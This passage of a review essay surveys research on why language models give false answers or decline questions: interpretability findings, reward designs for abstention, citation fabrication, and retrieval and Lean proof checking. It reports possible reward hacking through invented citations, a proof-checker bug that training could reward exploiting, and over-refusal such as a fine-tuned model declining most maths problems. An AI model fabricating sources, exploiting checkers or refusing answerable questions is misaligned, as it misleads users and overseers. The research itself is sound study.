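Earlier work on a different model supports part of this account. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, for features that distinguish known from unknown athletes, films, cities and songs. They counted something as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They found the features in the base model, and changing them also affected how often the assistant version declined to answer. They concluded that post-training had repurposed an existing recognition mechanism. If so, the network learned to recognise names in pretraining and to decline questions about unfamiliar ones in post-training.

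Ferrando and colleagues had pushed the feature for unknown entities far beyond its ordinary values. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) reproduced the strong effect, but found that values within the natural range barely changed how often the model declined. They also copied the feature's value from a question about an unknown entity into a matching question about a known one. This transferred only a small fraction of the normal difference in declining. The test can detect strong effects, because copying a set of features for subject-verb agreement in another small network changed the verb as expected. So the recognition feature probably tracks whether an entity is familiar, but has little effect by itself on whether the model declines.

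They then tried a broader measure of familiarity, the average difference in activations between known and unknown entities. In a Llama model, copying in the "unknown" value made the model decline to answer much more often, but removing it had little effect. In Gemma, the pattern was reversed. The same label can evidently describe different mechanisms in different models.

A signal that tracks truth or knowledge can even make a model's answers worse. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction that perfectly separated fake places, such as "Norlandia", from real ones. Yet activity along it made the model less likely to start declining to answer and more likely to make something up. Near the end of the network, the model was mainly set to copy the first part of the name into its answer. Ying and colleagues report a milder case, in which steering with their most general truth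 direction slightly worsened the model's answers, while steering with directions for particular subjects improved them.

### When the case for abstaining comes too late

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, gave ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights both answerable questions and unanswerable ones, such as questions about a text that lacks the needed fact. Just before the first word of each reply, they took the score of the most likely token that would begin an answer and subtracted the score of the most likely token that would begin an admission of ignorance. A positive difference predicted that the model would answer, and the prediction matched what the model then wrote 97.6% of the time.

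The difference was usually larger for answerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the networks contained information about whether a question had an answer. They still often answered questions that had none. The parts of the network that promoted answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that promoted declining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the outcome. Nguyen and colleagues amplified each group in turn. They also trained a small, separate classifier on the contributions of these parts to decide whether the model should answer. The table gives average percentages.

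| Change | Declined an answerable question | Answered an unanswerable one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 29.6 |
| Parts favouring an answer amplified | 21.0 | 41.8 |
| Parts favouring abstention amplified | 41.5 | 19.7 |
| Separate classifier decides | 12.7 | about 25 |

(The last figure follows from the classifier's overall accuracy of 81.4%, if the two kinds of question were equally common, as the other figures imply.)

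The middle rows show the trade-off that the Chomsky essay describes. The classifier reduced both failures, which was possible only because the activations contain information that the model's own decision does not use. It also improved decisions on two sets of questions it had not been trained on. This is good evidence that the networks allowed a better balance between the failures than the models achieved. However, the improvement required an added component and labelled examples, and the test covers only questions with no available answer, not errors such as a wrong date for a real battle.

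The order of events also differs from that in the Anthropic study, where declining was the default and familiarity suppressed it. Here, the tendency to answer built up first. The two studies used different models, questions and methods, so both descriptions may be right. The roles of the parts are not entirely clear-cut either, since removing those that favoured answering mostly made the models answer more, not less.

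### Hallucination-associated neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for the source of false answers in individual neurons, the smallest computing units of the network. They asked each model every trivia question ten times, then kept 1,000 questions it always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong. They trained a linear classifier on how much each neuron contributed to the answer, with a penalty that drove most of the weights to zero. Fewer than one neuron in a thousand kept a weight that predicted hallucination. The table shows how often classifiers using these "H-Neurons" correctly labelled new answers as true or false, with results for the same number of random neurons in brackets.

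| Model | Trivia | Biomedicine | Things that do not exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 78.4 (61.7) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 81.0 (61.1) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9 (62.0) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6 (65.2) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 (56.1) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 (68.4) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

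These classifiers carried over from trivia to biomedicine fairly well, unlike the probes of Azizian and colleagues. The exception is Llama-3.1-8B, where the H-Neurons did worse than random neurons on questions about invented things.

When Gao and colleagues turned these neurons down, the models generally became less likely to accept a false premise, follow a misleading text or abandon a right answer because a user doubted it. They also complied less with harmful requests. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode a general tendency to give people what they ask for, and that hallucination is one result of this tendency. This fits Anthropic's account, in which tendencies to answer and to decline compete, better than the idea that the neurons detect falsehood.

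Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the work on two models with four billion weights. Their classifiers also detected errors. For Gemma 3 4B, which has 348,160 neurons, a classifier using nine of them reached an AUROC of 0.81 on trivia, and one using eight reached 0.97 on biomedicine. But 19 of the 22 neurons selected across three question sets closely tracked other neurons that the method had passed over, and retraining on resampled data often selected different ones. This suggests that the selected neurons are a few of many whose activity accompanies errors, rather than the cause of those errors.

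Their causal test was weaker still. Silencing the "hallucination neurons" in Gemma lowered its accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, while silencing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. One possible reason accuracy fell rather than rose is that the researchers marked every refusal as wrong, so a model that guessed less would have scored lower, as on the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticise.

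For the dispute about architecture, the most important question is where the H-Neurons come from. Gao and colleagues applied the classifiers they had trained on assistants to the corresponding base models, and the classifiers still detected hallucinations well above chance in all six. In most of the models, post-training had also changed the H-Neurons less than other neurons. The tendency to hallucinate therefore appears to arise in pretraining and largely persist through post-training. Gao and colleagues attribute it to the objective of predicting the next token, which is plausible and agrees with the theorem of Kalai and colleagues about base models. But a network's design, objective and data all act together in pretraining. To separate their effects, someone would have to look for such neurons in a network without attention, such as Mamba, trained on the same text.

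## Experiments that change the training and keep the architecture

If the transformer's design caused false answers and evasions, retraining the same transformer should barely change how often they occur. In one test of this, the simulated shop, training for user satisfaction made the assistants much less truthful. Other experiments have followed models through several stages of post-training, or changed the reward to see whether the same networks can give fewer false answers and evasions.

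### Confidence before and after post-training

GPT-4 lost calibration during reinforcement learning, but its knowledge stayed mostly the same. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base model averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams and the post-trained model averaged 74.0%, although scores on individual exams moved by up to 12 points.

Such damage can be easy to correct. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues found that an assistant trained with RLHF looked very miscalibrated, but setting its temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on several tests. At that temperature, a model that had given two options 99% and 1% gives them 86% and 14%. The adjustment never changes which option comes first, so RLHF had exaggerated the model's confidence but left its ranking of the answers usable. They warned that more intensive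 training might do harm that changing the temperature can't repair.

It is less clear which stage of post-training harms calibration. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) finds that training on example instructions and answers hurt calibration more the longer it went on, and that RLHF afterwards did little further harm. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports poor calibration in models trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and improves it with further fine-tuning. The two findings are compatible because the 2025 paper compares those models with the further fine-tuned versions, not with models from earlier stages. The chat format may also contribute. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that assistants are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when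 the user supplies it.

### Teaching a model facts it does not know

Developers write example answers without knowing which facts the model already has. Some researchers suspected that this teaches models to make things up, because training rewards them for stating facts they have no basis for. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this idea on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They asked it short factual questions, such as where a place is, using ten prompts and 17 attempts per prompt. If it never gave the right answer, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts.

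The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the familiar ones. If the researchers stopped training when performance on separate questions peaked, the unknown facts did almost no harm. If they continued until the model had memorised everything, its accuracy on other questions fell. Each tenth of the training set that consisted of memorised unknown facts lowered test accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points, while each tenth that consisted of familiar facts raised it by about 0.7. Accuracy also fell on types of question that were not in the training set.

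Gekhman and colleagues then took a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model and replaced the answers for those facts with "I don't know". With the original answers and full training, the model answered every test question and got 38.8% right. With the replacements, it answered 55.6% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. Wrong answers fell from 61% to 21% of all questions, and right answers fell from 39% to 34%. The two cases used the same network and questions and differed only in the training labels.

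Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same effect in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. As the smallest Qwen model learned new facts, its accuracy on facts it had known well fell by about 15 points. When they penalized the model during training for moving its output probabilities away from those of an earlier copy, that accuracy fell by only about two points, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts.

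Kaplan and colleagues also tested why learning new facts made a model forget old ones. After learning facts about invented cities, such as that Bergadena is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the new places had random codes for names, such as Loc_fcfb42, it forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. This counts against Gekhman and colleagues' suggestion that the model learns a general habit of answering without knowledge, because the coded facts were just as unfamiliar and should have caused as much forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with old ones that the network represents in a similar way.

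Interference of this kind depends on how a network stores facts, so the architecture may well contribute to it, but a change in training removed most of it. The experiment provides less evidence about guessing in general, because Kaplan and colleagues counted only errors on questions the model had previously answered correctly.

### Citations that do not exist

Raters may prefer answers that cite sources without checking that the sources exist, so post-training could teach models to invent citations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) investigated this possibility. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure stands for. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before querying any model.

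The study used 900 questions about US federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third were about well-known works, a third about real but rarely cited ones, and a third had no correct citation. The main analysis covered twelve open-weight models in three families, with 8, 13 and 70 billion weights. Each family had a base model and versions from three successive stages of post-training: fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences, and the final release.

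Every model answered every question under four prompts, which produced 43,200 answers containing 40,840 citations. A program looked up each citation in databases of publications and court opinions, and a language model with web search checked the ones the program could not confirm.

On questions about rarely cited works, the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% at the final stage of training. The share also rose steeply on the other questions. Most of the increase had occurred by the end of fine-tuning on example answers, before any training on preferences.

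The low starting point is misleading, however, because base models seldom cite anything, and an answer without citations counted as free of fabrication. For the 13-billion-weight OLMo-2 model, 5.3% of the base version's answers contained a citation, compared with 76.3% of the final version's. Post-training taught these models to cite, but the low starting point doesn't show that the base models were more careful.

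Naboulsi's clearest result comes from changing the prompt, not the weights. Asking for at least two citations raised the fabrication rate in post-trained models from 34.2% to 73.7%, but lowered it in the base models from 9.0% to 0.8%. Longer answers have more room for citations, so Naboulsi also asked for an equally long answer without mentioning sources. The post-trained models' rate was then about 45%, so length explains only part of the increase. In a fourth prompt, Naboulsi told the models that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, which cut the share of answers with any citation from 68% to 32%.

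Naboulsi later added three models, including two with 72 billion weights. Across all fifteen models, the rate for rarely cited works rose from 8.1% to 44.8%. One of the added models, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, did not fit the pattern. Its fabrication rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when the prompt asked for citations, much as in a post-trained model, and Naboulsi does not know why.

The study did not support Naboulsi's more specific prediction that post-training would raise fabrication most for rarely cited works, where a real source exists but the model probably can't recall it. With twelve models, the increase for these works was not significantly larger than for well-known works (p = 0.12 before correction for multiple tests). This was weak evidence either way, because the design had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. With fifteen models, the chance was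 83%, and the estimated increase was slightly smaller for rarely cited works than for well-known ones.

The absolute rates are uncertain. Only one person, Naboulsi, labelled citations by hand to check the automated judge. In a sample of 150, the judge flagged 78% of the fabrications, and 78% of the citations it flagged were fabricated. The judge also became more likely to label a citation fabricated partway through the study, although this shift did not differ detectably between training stages.

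Naboulsi trained a simple scorer on surface features of citations to see whether a careless rater would favour the post-trained models. It scored the post-trained answer higher in 86% of pairs, but in only 52% when both answers had the same number of citations, so it was rewarding quantity. This result doesn't show whether human raters do the same.

Naboulsi's verdict on reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven". Obedience could explain the results equally well, since a model trained to follow instructions may write two citations when asked for two, whether or not it knows any. Deciding between these explanations would require training runs that differ only in the reward. The results are already relevant to the question of architecture, because models with the same design differed greatly in how often they fabricated.

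### Rewarding "I don't know"

Experiments on factual questions have isolated the reward. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, compared two ways of scoring the same model's answers. One gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including an admission of ignorance. The other was a three-way reward:

- +1 for a right answer
- 0 for "I don't know"
- −1 for a wrong answer

During training, the model answers each question several times. The algorithm, GRPO, computes an "advantage" for each reply, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. It then makes replies with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose a group has two replies, one false and the other "I don't know". Under the right-or-wrong reward both score −1, so both advantages are 0 and training favors neither. Under the three-way reward they score −1 and 0, so their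 advantages are −1 and +1.

Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions. The table gives Llama's results on CRAG questions not used in training, with and without retrieved documents, as percentages of all questions.

| Training | Right, no documents | Wrong, no documents | Declined, no documents | Right, documents | Wrong, documents | Declined, documents |
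|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 40.1 | 44.5 | 15.4 | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 42.8 | 57.2 | 0.0 | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| Three-way reward | 38.7 | 16.3 | 45.0 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |

Without documents, the model's false-answer rate was 41 percentage points lower with the three-way reward than with the right-or-wrong reward, and its right-answer rate was four points lower. This is a net loss of about one right answer for every eleven questions it declined. Qwen lost more right answers. Averaged over four sets of questions, its false answers fell from 70.6% to 12.9%, but its right answers fell from 28.6% to 18.6%, a loss of about a third.

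This is strong evidence that the architecture alone does not determine the rate of false answers, because the two trained versions of Llama started from the same weights and used the same questions and algorithm. The result fits the theorem of Kalai and colleagues, which sets a minimum error rate for base models but not for post-trained ones. The experiment cannot rule out that the architecture contributes, since another type of network might have done even better with the same reward.

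When given documents, the model trained with the three-way reward also gave more right answers and fewer false ones than the released model, contrary to the trade-off that the Chomsky essay implied.

How developers teach abstention also matters. Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama to imitate "I don't know" on questions it had never answered correctly, much as Gekhman and colleagues had done. On a test of school mathematics, the released model got 83.0% of the problems right. The fine-tuned version got 2.4% right and declined 91.3%, an extreme case of under-generation. The version trained with the three-way reward got 84.6% right and declined 2.7%.

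### Moving along the trade-off

A developer can make a model more or less cautious by changing the reward for "I don't know". Call that reward a, and let q be the chance that the model's answer is right. Answering earns q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, on average. The model therefore does best to answer only when

q > (1 + a)/2

An answer with a 60% chance of being right is worth 0.2 points on average. The model should give it if abstaining earns 0, but not if abstaining earns 0.5. Wei and colleagues trained Llama with three values of a and tested it on CRAG with documents:

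| Reward for "I don't know" | Model should answer above | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 removed 7.5 points of false answers and only 1.1 points of right ones. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 removed another 3.6 points of false answers, but also 6.1 points of right ones. About 63% of the answers lost in the second change were right, which is within the 50% to 75% range expected for those answers. Whether losing those right answers is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false answer does.

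*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that a moderate reward for abstaining can cut wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models. *KARL* (2026), however, argues that methods like that of Wei and colleagues still make models decline to answer too often.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) tries to prevent this in agents that search for information by setting a separate reward for declining each question. The basic reward is 1 − p\*, where p\* is the model's estimated chance of success, adjusted by a "courage" factor. Declining therefore earns 0.8 when p\* is 0.2, and 0.2 when p\* is 0.8. A penalty lowers the reward if the model starts to decline too often.

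### Scoring the model's stated confidence

A model can also answer every question and state how likely it is to be right. As *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) notes, a reward for correctness alone does nothing to discourage confident errors. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for misplaced confidence. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s is the confidence the model states, their reward is

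c − (s − c)²

A right answer given with 90% confidence gets a reward of 0.99, a wrong one at 90% gets −0.81, and a wrong one at 10% gets −0.01. If an answer has probability q of being right, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence s equals q, where the average is q². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true chance of being right.

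Some penalties for misplaced confidence would let a model gain by being wrong on purpose. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct would earn −0.19 on average even if the model stated its confidence as 50%, while an answer certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, would earn 0. Damani and colleagues prove that a model cannot gain this way under their squared penalty.

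In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions paired with paragraphs, some of which lacked the information needed to answer. They measured calibration error as the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, so 0 is perfect.

| Model | Right, trained task (%) | Calibration error, trained task | Right, six other tests (%) | Calibration error, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
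| Base model | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| Reward with confidence penalty | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |

Right-or-wrong training made calibration worse on the other tests, while the confidence penalty made it much better. Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from the prompt to think about uncertainty. The same prompt lowered the right-or-wrong version's calibration error on the trained task only from 0.37 to 0.34.

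The model still answered every question, so the penalty did not reduce false answers by itself. A user or a program has to decide which answers to discard. The penalty also lowered accuracy on the trained task by about one point. The average error on unfamiliar tests was large, at 0.21, and the model could still report high confidence in answers that contradicted each other.

### One model for many levels of risk

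A fixed reward trains a model to have one level of caution, but a doctor and a quiz player might want different levels. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) put a confidence target p in the prompt and used the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues had proposed for tests, which gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −p/(1 − p) for a wrong answer. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) reported that this kind of training failed because the model behaved almost identically whatever the target was.

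He and colleagues traced the failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Suppose one reply in a group of four is right and the other three are wrong. A wrong answer scores −1 with a target of 50% and −9 with a target of 90%. But the division cancels the difference, so in both cases the right reply has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The size of the penalty matters only when a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, which was rare.

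They solved this by subtracting the average without dividing. They also multiplied all the rewards by (1 − p)ᵇ, with b rising from 0 to 1 during training, so that the huge penalties at high targets would not outweigh everything else. The multiplication does not change when answering is worthwhile, because it scales every reward for a given target equally.

He and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with 4 billion and 30 billion weights and tested them on eight sets of questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the smaller model declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%. False answers fell from roughly 26% to 10% of all questions, but right answers also fell, from roughly 55% to 41%. That is a large loss of right answers, and the model still missed its 90% target.

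The caution can at least be reversed by setting the target to zero, at which point both models answered about as accurately as versions trained with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward. The same weights can therefore give many balances between false and missing answers, depending on the target in the prompt.

### When the model lacks the fact

These rewards do not supply missing facts, and they do not always get a model to abstain when it lacks one. On a verified version of SimpleQA, the smaller of He and colleagues' models got only 4.8% right when it had to answer, and the larger got only 8.3%. He and colleagues also scored the models across all the targets, with 1 − p points for a right answer, −p for a wrong one and zero for an abstention. The models averaged −0.11 and −0.13, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher. Right-or-wrong training gave even lower averages, −0.21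 and −0.31.

Wei and colleagues had more success with hard questions from CRAG, which almost no method could answer. Their model declined 84.5% of these questions and answered the other 15.5% falsely, whereas the version trained with the right-or-wrong reward answered nearly all of them falsely. One likely reason they did better than He and colleagues is that their model had trained on CRAG questions, while He and colleagues had trained theirs on mathematics and a different set of factual questions. Probes for truth also worked best on subjects they had been trained on, so recognising ignorance may be partly something a model has to learn subject by subject.

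## Systems that search for sources or have their output checked

If a person's birthday is missing from a model's training text, no reward can teach it to the model, but a search engine may find it. Many current systems connect a model to outside programs in one of two ways. In retrieve-then-answer, a search program finds relevant documents and the model reads them before answering. In generate-then-check, the model writes first, and a separate program tests the result and discards it if it fails.

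Retrieval only adds text to the prompt. This can make a right answer more likely, but the model may still use the text incorrectly or not at all. A checker works on the finished output, so it can block an error whatever its cause.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of writing a valid proof of some theorem each time it tries. With 300 independent attempts and a reliable checker, the system has a 95% chance of finding at least one valid proof, and it never releases a false one. Without the checker, the same attempts would give about three valid proofs and 297 bad ones, with nothing to tell them apart. The model can therefore propose freely while the checker supplies the constraint. (If the model has no chance of finding a proof, more attempts won't help, and the system returns nothing.)

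### Answers written from retrieved documents

Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) describes the usual design. A program turns the user's question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, looks for relevant documents by comparing that list with the documents' lists, and passes their text to the model. Legal publishers promoted this design as the cure for invented court cases and promised "hallucination-free" citations.

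Stanford researchers tested three of these products in 2024 on more than 200 legal questions. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI gave incorrect information more than 17% of the time, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research did so more than 34% of the time. All three did better than GPT-4. Some errors came from retrieving the wrong document, such as one that closely resembled the question but was out of date. One product presented the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions as current law, although the Supreme Court had overturned it in 2022. Another accepted a user's false premise that Justice Ginsburg had dissented from the decision legalising same-sex marriage, and gave reasons for her dissent.

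The researchers also counted answers that described the law correctly but cited a source that did not support them. They thought this might be worse than inventing a case. A lawyer can catch an invented case by looking up its name, but has to read a real one to find out that it does not support the answer.

In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) measured bad references and unsupported claims separately in newer models. They wanted harder questions because models with web search could already answer nearly all the easy ones. GPT-5-thinking with web search gets 95.1% right on SimpleQA. The smaller o4-mini and GPT-5-mini got about a fifth right without search.

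HalluHard has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model generates two follow-up questions in the role of the user, and each question includes an instruction to cite sources. A judging program then splits the answers into single claims and opens the full text of the cited sources. A claim fails if its source does not exist or does not support it. In programming, a whole answer fails if it uses a package or function that does not exist. The table gives failure rates as percentages.

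| Subject | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research papers | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

These failure rates include true claims attributed to the wrong source, so they are not rates of false statements. The questions are deliberately hard, and many concern little-known papers. On these questions, search halved Opus 4.5's average failure rate and reduced GPT-5.2-thinking's by more than a quarter.

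However, GPT-5.2-thinking did no better with search than without it on the legal questions, most of which come from the Stanford test. The small rise in the table means little, because changing how much the model reasoned moved its legal score between 25.7% and 33.5%. We cannot compare these figures with the 17% and 34% from 2024, because the Stanford researchers counted answers and Fan and colleagues counted claims.

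For research papers, Fan and colleagues also report how often the reference itself was bad. Subtracting that rate from the overall failure rate gives the share of claims whose cited source was real but did not support them.

| Model | Bad reference (%) | Real source, no support (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | 28.1 | 47.2 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, search | 6.4 | 46.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6 | 45.4 |
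| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 7.0 | 22.6 |

Search removed most of the bad references in both GPT-5.2-thinking and Opus 4.5. But GPT-5.2-thinking cited real sources that did not support its claims almost as often with search as without it. Hicks, Humphries and Slater had predicted something like this when they wrote that a model would use a database to make its text more convincing. Opus 4.5 fits their prediction much less well, since its unsupported claims fell by half.

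Some of the remaining problems come from the tools. Most research papers are PDFs, and the models could not open PDFs from the links they found. A developer can fix that without changing the network. The two models also searched differently. Claude cited more encyclopedias and GPT cited more research papers, which probably explains some of the gap between them.

The judging program is itself a generate-then-check system, and a developer could run something like it on every answer before a user sees it. In a small trial on about 120 claims, its judgments matched those of human annotators 97% of the time on whether the reference was sound, but only 88% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. The two annotators agreed with each other on 92.5% of the judgments about support. Such a check would catch many errors, but it would also miss some and block some good claims.

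### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematics allows a much stricter check. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that a formal proof breaks an argument into steps so basic that a computer can verify each one mechanically. The most widely used program for this is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. Lean relies on a small piece of trusted code, the kernel, to check proofs. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lecture 14*, call Lean a natural fit for AI because the kernel can check untrusted proofs, whether a professor or a language model wrote them.

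Ordinary software tests are weaker than proofs because they cover only the inputs somebody thought to try. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) describes a general-purpose AI that converted the compression library zlib into Lean. The new version passed the existing tests, and the AI then proved the code correct for every possible input.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an internal model, with results on 372 open problems in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. One of the released papers proves that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8.

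OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper, and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. OpenAI also revised 14 others.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog about Lean, reports that about 45% of the 722 papers came with Lean code and that the three withdrawn papers did not. We would expect this if the checker works, but it is very weak evidence that it does, because a single error led to all three withdrawals and more than half of the papers had no Lean code.

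### What a proof checker does not guarantee

If Lean accepts a proof, then barring a bug in Lean the formal statement follows from the axioms. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement says what the paper says. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

The statement looks right, but it is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean's kernel would therefore reject any attempted proof. An error that makes the theorem trivially true is more dangerous. If the condition on n were "at least 3 and less than 3", no number would satisfy it, and Lean would accept a one-line proof.

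Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. For one paper on a conjecture that had been open since 1960, the main theorem in the Lean code is a corollary from the paper, not the conjecture.

The two statements are much harder to compare in some cases than in others. The formal statement about the zeta function is nine lines long and uses a definition from Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts check. The company Axiom Math produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof fills tens of thousands of pages. Stating this theorem formally takes about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and Xena reports no known careful check of those for the "sporadic" groups. The best evidence that they are right is that the proof succeeded, since a wrong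 definition would probably have made the theorem false.

For related reasons, Lean experts are wary of calls to formalize all of mathematics as fast as possible. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, favour a large, coordinated effort but warn that a careless one would probably "do lasting damage".

Someone also has to be able to run the checker. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem came to 13 million lines of code in September. When the company asked a blogger for an outside opinion, his computer ran out of memory, and he could confirm that the code compiled only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

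The kernel can contain errors too. The release notes in Lean (2026) describe a bug, fixed in July, that let a malicious program get a proof of any statement accepted, even a false one. A second, independently written checker had a different bug, and a single proof could have exploited both. Such bugs are a greater worry with AI than with human mathematicians, because training that rewards accepted proofs would also reward exploiting them. But they are still a far smaller and better-defined weakness than relying on a language model to judge whether a source supports a claim.

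### Where the constraint comes from

Chomsky and his co-authors could take this as a concession. Lean's kernel is a set of explicit rules that determine which strings are proofs, so it is much more like the grammars of *Syntactic Structures* than like a neural network. If a model writes both good and bad proofs and needs the kernel to sort them, they could argue, the network itself has not learned to balance creativity with constraint.

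When a checker filters a model's output, the network has already excluded most of the wrong answers. Take a short proof of 100 tokens, with 1,000 possible tokens at each place. There are 10³⁰⁰ such strings, and almost none of them prove anything, so a checker fed random strings would almost certainly never find a proof. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts has ruled out nearly all of these strings before the checker sees any. The checker's final selection matters most to a reader who needs to know that the proof is right, but it excludes only a small share of the possible strings.

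More than half of OpenAI's papers came without Lean code, and by mid-November the company had withdrawn only three. This suggests that a model can write long, valid arguments without a formal check, but the evidence is limited. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders cannot tell how much checking or selection took place between the 4,000 problems and the 372. Some errors may also remain undiscovered, as the Cornell mathematician Alex Townsend told Retraction Watch he expects.

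A checker can also change the network's weights during training. If developers reward a model for proofs that Lean accepts, the model keeps what it learned after they remove Lean. In the theory of generation, labels that mark strings as invalid made validity and breadth compatible, and a checker can produce as many of those labels as developers' resources allow.

Whether an added component counts as part of the system is partly a matter of definition, but the choice can change whether a criticism holds. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with the test-maker's harness (the software around the model) and 99.9% with OpenAI's own. Despite the title, the higher score belongs to the combination, since a harness without a model would presumably score nothing. The score therefore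 helps answer a criticism of a product such as ChatGPT, but not a criticism of the network.

If "architecture" means the network alone, the claim that it causes these errors is easier to defend for facts such as birthdays, which a network cannot work out, than for proofs. A theorem follows from its axioms, so a network that knows the axioms has all the information it needs to prove the theorem. It may lack reliability or computing time, but nobody has shown that training cannot supply enough of both. Retrieval and the Lean proof checker leave the transformer unchanged, so their success does not support the idea that developers need a different network.

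### People with references and reviewers

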